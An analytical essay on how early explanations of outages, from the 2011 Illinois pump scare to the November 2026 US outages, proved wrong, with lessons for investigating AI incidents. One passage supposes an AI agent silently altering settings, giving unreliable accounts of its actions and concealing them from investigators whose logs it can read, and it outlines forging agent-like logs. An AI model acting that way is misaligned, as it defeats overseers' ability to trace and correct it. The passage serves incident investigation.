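President Bush and Prime Minister Chrétien ordered a joint investigation the day after the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) officially established the cause about three months later, in November. The dispute over where the failure began seems to have done little harm beyond some ill feeling, because engineers could restore power without settling it. The joint inquiry also meant that neither country had to accept the other's verdict.

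### A login from Russia

In November 2011, a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address in June. The utility told the federal environmental agency, and the news reached the state's fusion center, an office where police and federal agencies pool intelligence. On 10 November the center issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which alleged that an intruder had turned the control system on and off until the pump failed.

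On 18 November the security consultant Joe Weiss posted details of the leaked report on his blog, according to Time's *Hackers Blow Up Illinois Water Utility…or Not*. News stories soon reported that a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure for the first time, although no customers had lost water. Five days after Weiss's post, ICS-CERT, the federal team that handles attacks on industrial systems, announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion.

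The "Russian hacker" was Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who had helped set up the control system. He was on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the utility called and asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. His username appeared next to the Russian address in the log. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," he told Zetter (2011) in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*. Whoever wrote the fusion center's report assumed that a hacker had stolen his password.

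The log entry was accurate, but an internet address shows only where a connection came from, not who made it or why. The five months between the login and the failure also made the login weaker evidence of an attack. Someone who searches a long log after a failure will probably find something odd. If each month has a 20 percent chance of a login that would look suspicious later, the chance of at least one in five months is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, even if nobody ever attacks the utility.

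The utility's operators had also noticed glitches in their remote access for two or three months. The fusion center already suspected a hacker, so it treated these ordinary glitches as further signs of the intruder in its report. Mimlitz told Zetter that the computer was old and that another contractor had modified it badly.

The error sent an investigation team to Illinois and led to some frightening headlines. Nobody accepted responsibility. The state police said that federal agencies had compiled the report, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that it had never approved the report. The fusion center's internal review concentrated on how the report had leaked. DHS officials later told Senate investigators that the report had served its purpose, which was to "generate interest", according to Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*.

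A little over five years later, the electric utility in Burlington, Vermont, reported suspicious internet traffic to federal authorities, who told it that other companies had seen the same traffic. The utility's manager told Fortune (2017) that someone in the government took the report as evidence of a Russian intrusion into the grid and leaked it to the Washington Post, which published the story before checking with the utility. In both cases, a company reported something odd as a precaution, and someone further from the evidence interpreted it as an attack.

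### Engineers who suspected an attack

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of those sites began to see error pages. The company's engineers wrongly suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many hijacked devices flood a network with traffic. The chief executive explained in detail how they made this mistake in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), published the same day.

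At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions in a database. A routine query then began returning duplicate rows. The query built a file for the company's Bot Management system, which uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 features (the traits the model uses), and the software that loaded it crashed. Visitors to customers' websites first saw errors at 11:28.

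Two things made this look like an attack. First, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because the query ran every five minutes on a cluster that engineers were updating gradually, so it produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the cluster it reached. Second, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment and doesn't depend on Cloudflare. Some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both.

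Prince calls the status page's failure a coincidence. Worried customers all loading the page at once might instead have overwhelmed it, though his account doesn't suggest this. Either way, the engineers inferred from the two simultaneous failures that a single attacker had caused both.

Engineers also worried in the internal chat that this was another in a recent series of attacks. In the months before the outage, Cloudflare had publicly stopped some of the largest attacks ever recorded, as SC Media pointed out. That history made an attack more likely than it would have been at most companies, but not more likely than a faulty change. Faulty changes are a common cause of outages, and Cloudflare had made one 23 minutes before the first errors.

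Until 13:05 the engineers tried measures such as limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. By 13:37 they were confident that the configuration file was the cause, and by 14:30 they had replaced it and most traffic was flowing. The wrong diagnosis therefore lasted about two hours at most. It's impossible to say how much sooner they would have restored service if they had examined recent changes first, but the repair took less than an hour once they had identified the cause.

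The suspicion of an attack stayed mostly inside the company, where engineers could test it, and the company began its public account by saying that there had been no attack. If a minister had repeated the engineers' first theory on television at noon, the minister would have been wrong, even though the theory came from the best-informed people available.

Much of the internet went down after people changed a database and ordinary software failed to handle a file that was too large. The file was for an AI system, so a headline could accurately have said that it caused the outage, even though the model had not malfunctioned.

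### Malware that pointed to the wrong country

Before the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malware shut down display monitors, disabled the Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. This was a real attack, but the security company Kaspersky, which described the damage in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, at first wrongly attributed it to the Lazarus group. Analysts link Lazarus to North Korea.

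Analysts have to infer an attacker's nationality. They compare the malware's code with earlier malware, look at how the attackers moved through the network and which servers they used, and ask who had a motive. A clue is strong evidence for one group if that group would probably leave it and other groups probably wouldn't. Much of what analysts find is weaker. In this case, the malware and a known Lazarus program both deleted files by overwriting them with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Kaspersky considered this only a weak link, since different programmers can easily write similar routines.

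The malware also contained what looked like much stronger evidence, a "Rich header" identical to one in earlier Lazarus programs. A Rich header is a small block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a program to record which versions of the tools built it. An exact match is very unlikely to happen by accident.

Suppose an analyst gives Lazarus a 20 percent chance of being responsible before seeing the header. Lazarus would leave this header 90 percent of the time, and any other attacker would match it by accident one time in a thousand. If nobody would fake the header, the match raises the estimate to more than 99 percent. But if one in five other attackers would copy it to frame Lazarus, the match raises the estimate only to about 53 percent.

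Researchers discovered the forgery when they checked the header's features by hand and found that it could not have belonged to the program's actual code. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, they went back to the header because their work at the affected site in South Korea had turned up motives and some methods that didn't look like Lazarus. Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from the Lazarus programs. It found further support for this in a second copy of the malware, which was uploaded to a scanning service on the day of the opening ceremony.

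Others had been cautious earlier. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) noted that the code resembled the work of several unrelated groups, which might be a sign of a false flag, an operation meant to incriminate someone else. The analysts who waited had the same malware to study as those who didn't, but were less willing to draw conclusions from resemblance.

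Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March 2018, refuting the wrong explanation about a month after the attack. Governments took another 31 months to formally name the culprit. The British government publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a reference work on cyber law. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers the same day.

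The mistake seems to have done little damage, but it could have been serious. North Korean athletes were competing in Pyeongchang during a rare thaw between the two Koreas, and an official accusation against North Korea might have ended it. The Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk worried more about the long run. He told reporters that if forgeries spread, the industry would make many mistakes and "people will lose trust" (Reuters, *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*).

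### An official false alarm

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones and broadcasters through the official warning system. The alert said a ballistic missile was on its way, told people to take shelter immediately and added, "This is not a drill."

Hawaii's emergency management agency realised very quickly that its missile alert was false, but it took 13 minutes to post an authoritative correction on social media and 38 minutes to send one through the alert system, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, a summary of the federal inquiry. People who saw the alert on their phones and stayed off social media had to wait for the second correction or for someone to tell them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator that investigated, found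 that the state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, according to Next TV's *FCC*.

The error frightened people, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* described widespread panic. The head of the agency resigned, and the agency dismissed the employee who sent the alert.

Officials then gave a doubtful account of the mistake. On the day of the alert, Governor David Ige said an employee had pushed the wrong button, but the employee said he had mistaken the drill for a real attack. In its preliminary report on 30 January, the FCC was unsure whether this was true. In its final report in April, it concluded that he had believed the threat was real. He had failed to hear or understand the instructions that it was an exercise.

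These explanations call for different fixes. A second confirmation screen might stop someone from pressing the wrong button, but it won't stop someone who believes a missile is coming. Hawaii's own report blamed the software's design along with management controls and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, so the screen needed fixing too. But the "wrong button" explanation left out the confusion between two shifts over an unannounced drill, and officials gave the public no account of that confusion for 17 days.

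### A blackout with many explanations

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Twenty-three minutes later, a fake CNN article appeared on Facebook, which falsely claimed that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had blamed a Russian cyberattack. The Commission and CNN Portugal both disowned the text, but it continued to spread in several languages, according to *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es.

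At 16:01 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported that Portugal's grid operator, REN, had blamed the blackout on a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" in Spain. Within seven minutes, Sky News, the BBC and CNN Portugal had published the same explanation, and CNN Portugal cited an alert from the Reuters news agency. REN denied the next day that it had said this, and Reuters withdrew its report. Spain's weather service had recorded nothing unusual. When Maldita.es checked on 7 May, nine days after the blackout, the BBC and Sky News had still not corrected their articles.

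These outlets were probably repeating one another or the same alert, so their agreement added little evidence, though it must have looked convincing. The technical language will also have helped convince readers, since few know enough about power lines to doubt an "induced atmospheric vibration", another explanation that REN had supposedly offered.

That afternoon the president of Andalusia, Juan Manuel Moreno, announced that a blackout of this size could only be the result of a cyberattack (Finch, 2025, *A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack*). He was relying on his region's cybersecurity centre and inferring a large cause from a large effect. Portugal's national centre said there was no evidence of an attack. A Portuguese minister, Manuel Castro Almeida, was more careful when asked about a cyberattack, saying it was possible but unconfirmed (Lusa, 2025, *Portugal*).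 But he wrongly listed Germany among the countries without power. The headline reported that a minister had acknowledged a possible cyberattack.

On 29 April, official statements about the blackout differed. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said its preliminary analysis ruled out a cybersecurity incident at its control centre (Clark and Weise, 2025). The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said the government would not rule out any hypothesis until it had done its own analysis (La Moncloa, 2025). The same day, a judge opened an investigation into possible cyberterrorism, noting in the court order that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility (Audiencia Nacional, 2025).

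All of these statements were compatible, because the operator was talking about its own control centre, the prime minister about the whole electricity system, and the judge about what he was entitled to investigate. But to someone reading the headlines, one official had ruled out a cyberattack while two others were looking for one. Jones (2025) reported in *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* that the far-right party Vox accused the government and the operator of knowing the cause and hiding it. Nobody knew the cause yet, and investigators took almost 11 months to publish their final explanation.

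*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives no single root cause for the blackout. Generators help to keep a grid's voltage within limits by absorbing reactive power. Earlier that day, operators had damped some unstable swings in the grid, which also raised the voltage. In the last minute before the blackout, a group of generators in Granada disconnected, and because they no longer absorbed reactive power, the voltage rose further. Equipment elsewhere then disconnected as protection against the high voltage, which raised the voltage again. Twenty-four seconds after the Granada generators disconnected, the last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected as well.

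Within hours of the blackout, some people had blamed renewable energy. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How not to talk about a blackout* objects that experts later found the trigger to be a voltage surge, "not green energy". That contrast is too simple, because the way renewable plants were run helps explain the surge. ENTSO-E's list of contributing factors includes many wind and solar plants running in a mode that did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. It also includes conventional plants failing to control the voltage as intended, and equipment that operators had to switch by hand, too slowly to help. The claim that "renewables caused the blackout" names one real factor out of many and wrongly implies that wind and sunshine themselves were to blame.

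The court case over the sabotage theory lasted until 12 January 2026, when the judge closed it for lack of even minimal signs of terrorist sabotage, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). By then the government's investigation had found no sign of an attack on the operator, and the chair of ENTSO-E's board had said in October that nothing in its findings pointed to one. The harm done by all these theories is hard to measure. They don't appear to have delayed the engineers, who had restored power throughout the region by the next day, but they led to a court case in Spain that lasted more than eight months and a dispute over energy policy that began long before the evidence was available.

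### The seven cases compared

| Case | First explanation | True cause | Time to correction | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A minor problem, then a possible explosion | A stuck valve and misread instruments; no risk of a hydrogen explosion | Days for the explosion scare, years for the full damage | A utility that minimised, a regulator that miscalculated, and no agreed account |
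| North American blackout, 2003 | A fault on the other side of the border | Untrimmed trees, failed alarms and operator error in Ohio | About 3 months | Officials who took the path of the failure for its origin |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Sabotage by a Russian hacker | An electrical or mechanical fault in the pump | 13 days from the report, 5 from the blog post | One log entry that nobody checked with the man it named |
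| Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | An incoming missile, then "the wrong button" | An employee mistook a drill for an attack | 38 minutes for the missile, 17 days or more for the mistake | A confused handover and no plan for a correction |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korean hackers | Russian military intelligence, according to the US and UK | 1 month to expose the forgery, 32 to name the culprit officially | Deliberate deception |
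| Iberian blackout, 2025 | A cyberattack or rare weather | A chain of voltage failures with many causes | 1 day for the weather story, almost 11 months for the final cause | Fake statements, copied news and guesses by politicians |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A DDoS attack | A database change that made a file too large | About 2 hours | Two simultaneous failures, soon after real attacks |

Investigators could often rule out a suspected cause well before they found the real one. In Illinois, the federal team rejected the hacker theory while it was still analysing why the pump had failed. In Spain, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, reported on the second day that it had found no intrusion at its control centre, but the full explanation came the following spring. Such findings are valuable to a worried public if officials say exactly what they have checked. Red Eléctrica had examined only its own control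 systems, but many people thought it had ruled out a cyberattack on anyone.

Qualifications tended to disappear as people passed information on. In Illinois, a log entry that began as a curious login was described as a Russian attack by the time it reached the press, after passing from a repairman to the utility, a federal agency, the fusion center, a mailing list and a blog. This looks like the distortion Allport and Postman produced in their chains of storytellers, except that these were professionals passing on written reports. Each could assume that someone earlier had checked the facts.

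Correction was quickest when the people who had made the mistake wanted to fix it and had the evidence to do so. Cloudflare's engineers had the logs, the database and a strong reason to find out they were wrong, while the fusion center had only a fragment of a log and nothing to fix. Hawaii complicates this pattern, because the agency had all the information it needed within minutes but was delayed by having no way to send the correction.

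Silence had a different effect in each case. In Hawaii, officials' silence left people with only a false warning to go on. In Spain, investigators had nothing definite to say for weeks, and critics took this as concealment. Recorded Future declined to name a culprit because it lacked the evidence, and that decision turned out to be right, but its readers were security specialists, who are used to open questions.

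### Why memorable cases exaggerate the danger

These seven cases were studied because they involved a mistake, so they can't show how often officials or engineers are wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 outages the first official explanation is wrong 50 times, and that writers later retell 10 of those mistakes, because they make good stories, but only 1 of the 950 correct explanations. Then 10 of the 11 retold explanations, or 91 percent, would be wrong, even though the true rate was 5 percent. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to list outages without knowing whether the first explanation was right, and then check every one.

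The selection also makes false suspicions of an attack easier to see than attacks mistaken for accidents. In Illinois, Spain and Cloudflare's offices, people suspected an attack that never happened. Those cases don't justify nearly always assuming an accident, because attackers have cut off power before, including in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, as Finch mentions. While the Stuxnet malware was destroying centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, engineers there reportedly spent months replacing them without realising that anyone was attacking. A mistake like theirs makes a less interesting story while it lasts, because people see only faulty equipment, and if no one ever discovers the attack, the case is recorded as an ordinary breakdown.

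Investigators can correct only the explanations they examine, so well-documented wrong explanations are likely to come from events important enough to attract a good inquiry. Wrong explanations of smaller failures may never be corrected. For AI, the record probably leaves out, in particular, failures in which AI's role went unnoticed. For example, an operator who restarts a server and blames "a software glitch" will never learn that an AI agent had changed its settings.

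Case histories are better at showing that an error can happen, and how, than at showing how often it does. In the Illinois case, several agencies overlooked a name written beside the suspicious address, and in the Cloudflare case, experts with full access spent part of a morning looking for an attacker who did not exist. Such errors are worth preparing for even if they are not typical. The times to correction are a less reliable guide because the evidence available differed greatly between events, but they do show that a wrong explanation can realistically be corrected within hours for some failures and not for others.

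### What carries over to AI incidents

An AI agent that edits a payment system's code every day would produce many more coincidences than the Illinois contractor did, so investigators would always be able to find a suspicious entry in the log. But Cloudflare's engineers would have been right to suspect a recent change, because one caused their outage. Both cases support undoing the agent's latest edit early, before anyone knows whether it caused the incident.

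Some AI incidents allow a simple check like the phone call that nobody made in Illinois. An engineer who finds a strange action by an agent can ask the staff who gave it the task whether they requested that action, which would explain it. If nobody did, which is when people would most want an explanation, there may be no one who can give one, and the agent's own explanation is unreliable.

Forging evidence to blame someone else may be easier than it was in 2018. Whoever built Olympic Destroyer had to copy an obscure header from another group's programs. An attacker who wanted to blame an AI agent could write a few log entries in plain English that sounded like an agent's, and many people have read enough chatbot text to find them convincing. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the fake header by comparing it with the code around it. Investigators could similarly check an agent's supposed log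 against records the attacker did not control, such as the developer's list of requests to the model.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island resembles an AI incident in how people felt about the technology beforehand. The President's Commission on the accident thought people feared radiation more because, unlike a flood, it can't be seen, heard or smelled, and because they had first encountered nuclear energy as a bomb. People can't see an AI system spreading through a network either, and many first met the idea in films about machines that turn on their makers. The commission advised the industry and the press to make extraordinary preparations for handling information, and found that neither they nor the regulator had done so.

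Explanations of a grid failure are easier to check than explanations of an AI incident. European law required an expert panel to investigate the Iberian blackout, and the panel's 49 members included regulators and grid operators from unaffected countries. They could compare measurements from many companies and test each explanation against the laws of physics. After an AI incident, the developer may hold most of the evidence, and it can't always reproduce what its system did.

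Olympic Destroyer is the only one of the seven incidents in which someone tried to mislead the investigators, and specialists took a month to recognise a single forged clue. By then the attack was over, and the malware could not react to what they found. An AI system that concealed its actions might still be running on the network while investigators searched, with access to the logs they were reading.

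## The United States outages of November 2026

AI was an early suspect in the outages of November 2026, unlike in the seven older cases. Within six days, failures hit Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications. On the fifth day, the homeland security secretary said on television that he believed AI was behind the failures. The outages are the closest thing so far to a live test of how people would explain a serious AI incident, because people were explaining failures in essential services before engineers had finished investigating, and AI was a plausible cause. But the outages were much milder than the AI incidents people fear most, and it is still unclear how far AI was involved.

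### What failed and what each organisation blamed

Microsoft's outage began on Thursday 12 November and disrupted Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online around the world for nearly 24 hours. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that the company blamed a bug that had gone unnoticed since July, combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity. Microsoft said the outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents, which left open whether AI had helped write the faulty code in July.

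On Friday afternoon, controllers who guide flights across the country began to lose radar and radio contact intermittently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) and the FAA's later account give this sequence, in Eastern Time:

| Time on 13 November | Event |
|---|---|
| About 3:30 p.m. | Instability spreads across 17 of the FAA's 22 long-distance control centres |
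| 3:36 p.m. | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy tells reporters about the "instability" |
| 3:54 p.m. | The FAA orders the ground stop, with roughly 3,500 flights in the air |
| 4:16 p.m. | Duffy posts that a communication issue is affecting "all" the centres |
| 5:00 p.m. | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin says there is no indication of a threat to the country, and that the government is still looking for the cause |
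| 7:00 p.m. | Airlines have cancelled 3,719 flights and delayed 10,218 |
| 8:15 p.m. | The FAA lifts the ground stop |
| 8:30 p.m. | Duffy and Mullin brief the press |

The business software company Workday also had an outage that Friday, according to Sabin (2026) in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*. On Monday 16 November, Chase's online banking and payments were disrupted for hours. People who banked at Wells Fargo, US Bank or Bank of America said that their transactions with Chase were delayed too. Later that day, United Airlines briefly held its departing flights. Apple services and the NSA's network failed on Tuesday, according to Watford (2026) in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*.

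| Organisation | Start of failure | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | An old bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| FAA | 13 November | A flood of data that destabilised older equipment, later traced to the installation of a router |
| Chase | 16 November | A software bug; an FBI official pointed to a software release from earlier that day |
| United Airlines | 16 November | "A technology problem" |
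| Apple | 17 November | A separate technical issue, according to officials |
| NSA | 17 November | A separate technical issue, according to officials; a botched patch, according to a senator's office |

None of these organisations publicly blamed AI. The connection to AI came from politicians, commentators and people describing what Congress had heard in private.

### The search for the cause of the ground stop

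Of all the outages, the ground stop has the best-documented cause. On Friday night, Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. On Saturday, Duffy said the cause was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment".

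The FAA published its first detailed account on Sunday, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the network. Early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers from the same maker and stopped installing new ones, but said the root cause was still under investigation.

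NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reported the fuller account that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. An L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was stopping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. Eighteen days after the ground stop, Bedford still called the bad installation the "preliminary" root cause, according to ABC News.

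The companies and officials involved described the same event differently:

- L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, that the recent switch from copper to fibre had made this worse, and that it had asked the manufacturer for a software change.
- The router's maker said the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer".
- Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and monitored the network inadequately, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also admitted that the FAA's oversight had been too weak.

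These accounts could all be true. A technician could have misconfigured a router on a faulty line, and another type of router in the network could have handled the result badly. The parties disagree more about blame than about the cause, and each company emphasised the part that someone else would have to fix. *Preventing the Next Ground Stop*, the Senate Commerce Committee's page for the 2 December hearing, lists Duffy as the only witness. After he testified, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The company welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs.

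The early official explanations of the ground stop were fairly good. Duffy was wrong that the problem affected all the centres, but within a day he had named contractor error as one of two possibilities, and nothing since has contradicted him. On Friday he blamed old technology, which was only half right. Old equipment failed under a surge of data, but the surge began when someone installed a new router. Blaming old technology also supported his budget request. The administration had asked for $30 billion for air traffic control a few days before the ground stop, and it raised the figure to $50 billion three days afterwards. Bedford said it was "above my pay grade" when Representative Jesús García asked why the administration needed another $20 billion.

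Contractor error was also a sensible first guess given the FAA's history. In 2009 a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. In January 2023 an outage grounded flights across the country and prompted fears of a cyberattack, until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files. Two cases are limited evidence of the cause, but they are better evidence than the scale of the failure. Some people online assumed that a new AI tool at the FAA had caused the ground stop. Nothing in the accounts from the FAA, L3Harris or the router's maker supports this.

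### What officials said about the whole week

By Monday, officials were answering a harder question, which was why so many things had failed at once.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Markwayne Mullin, homeland security secretary | "I believe that it's the SI" |
| 16 November, same interview | Mullin | "With 98% certainty, we're not seeing a cyber attack"; the incidents were "all individually unrelated" |
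| 17 November | Hakeem Jeffries, leader of the House Democrats | Unclear whether the outages were all infrastructure problems or involved "some malignant activity" |
| 17 November | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | "Zero evidence" that the outages were connected |
| 18 November | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | "Separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" |
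| 18 November | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner | Botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the bank outages |

Mullin's Friday statement was close to a good holding statement. He said what the government had seen no sign of, limited this to "as of right now", and added that officials were still looking for a cause. On Monday night, he repeated on Fox News a theory from a contact in the technology industry, whom he refused to name except to say that it wasn't Elon Musk. He used the term "SI", short for "super intelligence", which Lichtenberg describes as the administration's preferred term for AI. Viewers who didn't know this could easily have thought he meant a machine far cleverer than people.

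The contact's theory, which was less alarming than the term, was that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems too slow to keep up. Mullin compared this to altering one thing in a house and finding that everything else starts to change. So he could consistently believe that AI was breaking things and be nearly certain that nobody was attacking. "The SI" is harder to reconcile with "all individually unrelated", since he was offering one cause for outages he called unrelated. Perhaps he meant that AI had separately made each failure more likely, but he didn't say so.

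Rubio was more definite, saying that the Microsoft outage had nothing to do with the FAA's and that the FAA's had nothing to do with the banks', according to CBS News' *Rubio says there's "zero evidence" recent tech outages are related* (2026). Clayton told a House committee the next day that the outages were not "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack".

Warner's office seemed to contradict Rubio and Clayton only because "connected" can mean several things. Rubio denied that one outage had caused another, Clayton denied that one attacker had caused several, and Warner's office said that several organisations had made similar mistakes under the same pressure. A viewer who heard on Tuesday that the outages had no connection and on Wednesday that AI-driven patches linked two of them could reasonably conclude that someone was lying.

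The evidence for the patch explanation is mostly second-hand. Forlini quotes Warner's spokesperson and cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Chase's public explanation mentioned only a software bug, and the FBI official mentioned only a software release. A release can contain security patches, so these accounts may describe the same thing, but neither Chase nor the FBI official publicly linked them. Bank of America had said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. This shows that banks were working hard on patches, but not that patches caused Monday's trouble. The delays that Bank of America's customers reported involved transactions with Chase.

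### Sorting the claims about AI

People who said that AI had caused the outages meant very different things by it.

| Kind of AI involvement | Claim in November 2026 | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts harmfully without instructions | "Rogue AI" was attacking banks and airlines | None made public; Microsoft denied that AI agents were involved in its outage |
| A person attacks with the help of AI | Hackers had used AI to bring down several systems | None made public; officials repeatedly said they saw no sign of an attack |
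| A change that AI wrote or prompted breaks something | AI-written code overwhelmed old systems, or people rushed out patches for flaws that AI had found | Second-hand reports about rushed patches at the banks and the NSA; only a hunch about AI-written code |
| AI is present but irrelevant | A new AI tool at the FAA had caused the ground stop | The FAA traced the failure to a router |

Mullin's contact and Warner's office both described a change that went wrong, but they blamed different steps. The obvious remedy for faulty AI-written code is more careful review, but AI's code may not have been at fault if AI found real flaws and people then patched them too quickly. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else a repair will break. He added that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems the patch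 affects.

Delaying updates is also risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can use a known flaw before anyone repairs it. He compared patching quickly to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. If he is right, some outages are worth accepting in order to have fewer break-ins, and an official who says only that "AI caused the outage" hides that choice from the public.

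It is also unclear whether an outage of this kind would be an AI incident. It could count under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm, because nobody would have been installing that patch that week if the AI hadn't discovered the flaw. But a human researcher who found the same flaw could have caused the same rush. AI differs in how many flaws it finds. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on "a deluge of patches". His company sells protection against the attacks the patches are meant to prevent, so he is well placed to see the problem but also has an interest in people worrying about it.

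### Headlines that went further than the articles

Lichtenberg's article appeared in Fortune on 17 November, under a headline saying that the White House had begun to "admit" that "rogue AI" was attacking people's bank accounts and airline tickets. The article says that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave another explanation, and that Mullin's description sounded more like theirs than like a rogue superintelligence. The headline presented one secretary's belief as the White House's view, a theory as an admission, and a side effect as an attack. The same web page also carried a more accurate title, which said that Mullin "floats" AI as the cause, so readers would have learned quite different things depending on which title they saw.

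Other headlines had smaller errors. Sabin wrote in Axios that nobody knew who ran the bot accounts spreading conspiracy theories about the outages. Later that day, National Review published Rothman (2026) under the headline *Suspected Foreign Bots Fuel Conspiracy Theories and Panic Over Tech Outages*. The firm that analyzed the bots had seen some foreign influence and a "small number" of accounts aligned with foreign states, but it couldn't say how many of the bots were foreign.

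According to the headline of Ma (2026), *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) "withdrew extra cash". The article describes two worried officials, one of whom took out cash.

### Reasons for doubt and reasons for suspicion

In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), two experts said that people were seeing a pattern that wasn't there. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, said the incidents had very little in common. She described them as cascading failures, a decades-old problem that has "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". She compared a cascade to a broken traffic light at a busy junction, where cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is jammed. At Microsoft, overloaded servers received so much traffic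 that they struggled to recover. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, said that people see patterns in everything and generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

Fong-Jones explains persuasively how the failures grew, but something still had to start the cascade. The traffic light can fail because of a worn-out bulb or because an AI tool sent it a bad update, and the jam will look the same. Schneier's point is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the outages must be connected, but it also applies to clusters with a common cause, so it can't show whether these outages were connected.

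Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a well-known critic of AI companies, disagreed. He told Lichtenberg that he doubted that the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. He shared the "intuition" of Mullin's contact. The ground stop had helped strand him in Newark for almost 48 hours. In a post that day, he wrote that AI appeared to be partly responsible for America's failing infrastructure.

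Marcus was right that the investigations were incomplete. The FAA took another two weeks to explain the technician's part in the ground stop, but its explanation was evidence against AI involvement. His distrust of the companies is also reasonable, because a bank that has told customers its systems are safe has good reason to say "software bug" and give no further details. But that distrust isn't evidence that AI caused the outages. Marcus also treated Mullin's interview as an official acknowledgement that AI might be involved. Mullin was repeating an unnamed contact's theory, so their agreement added little evidence.

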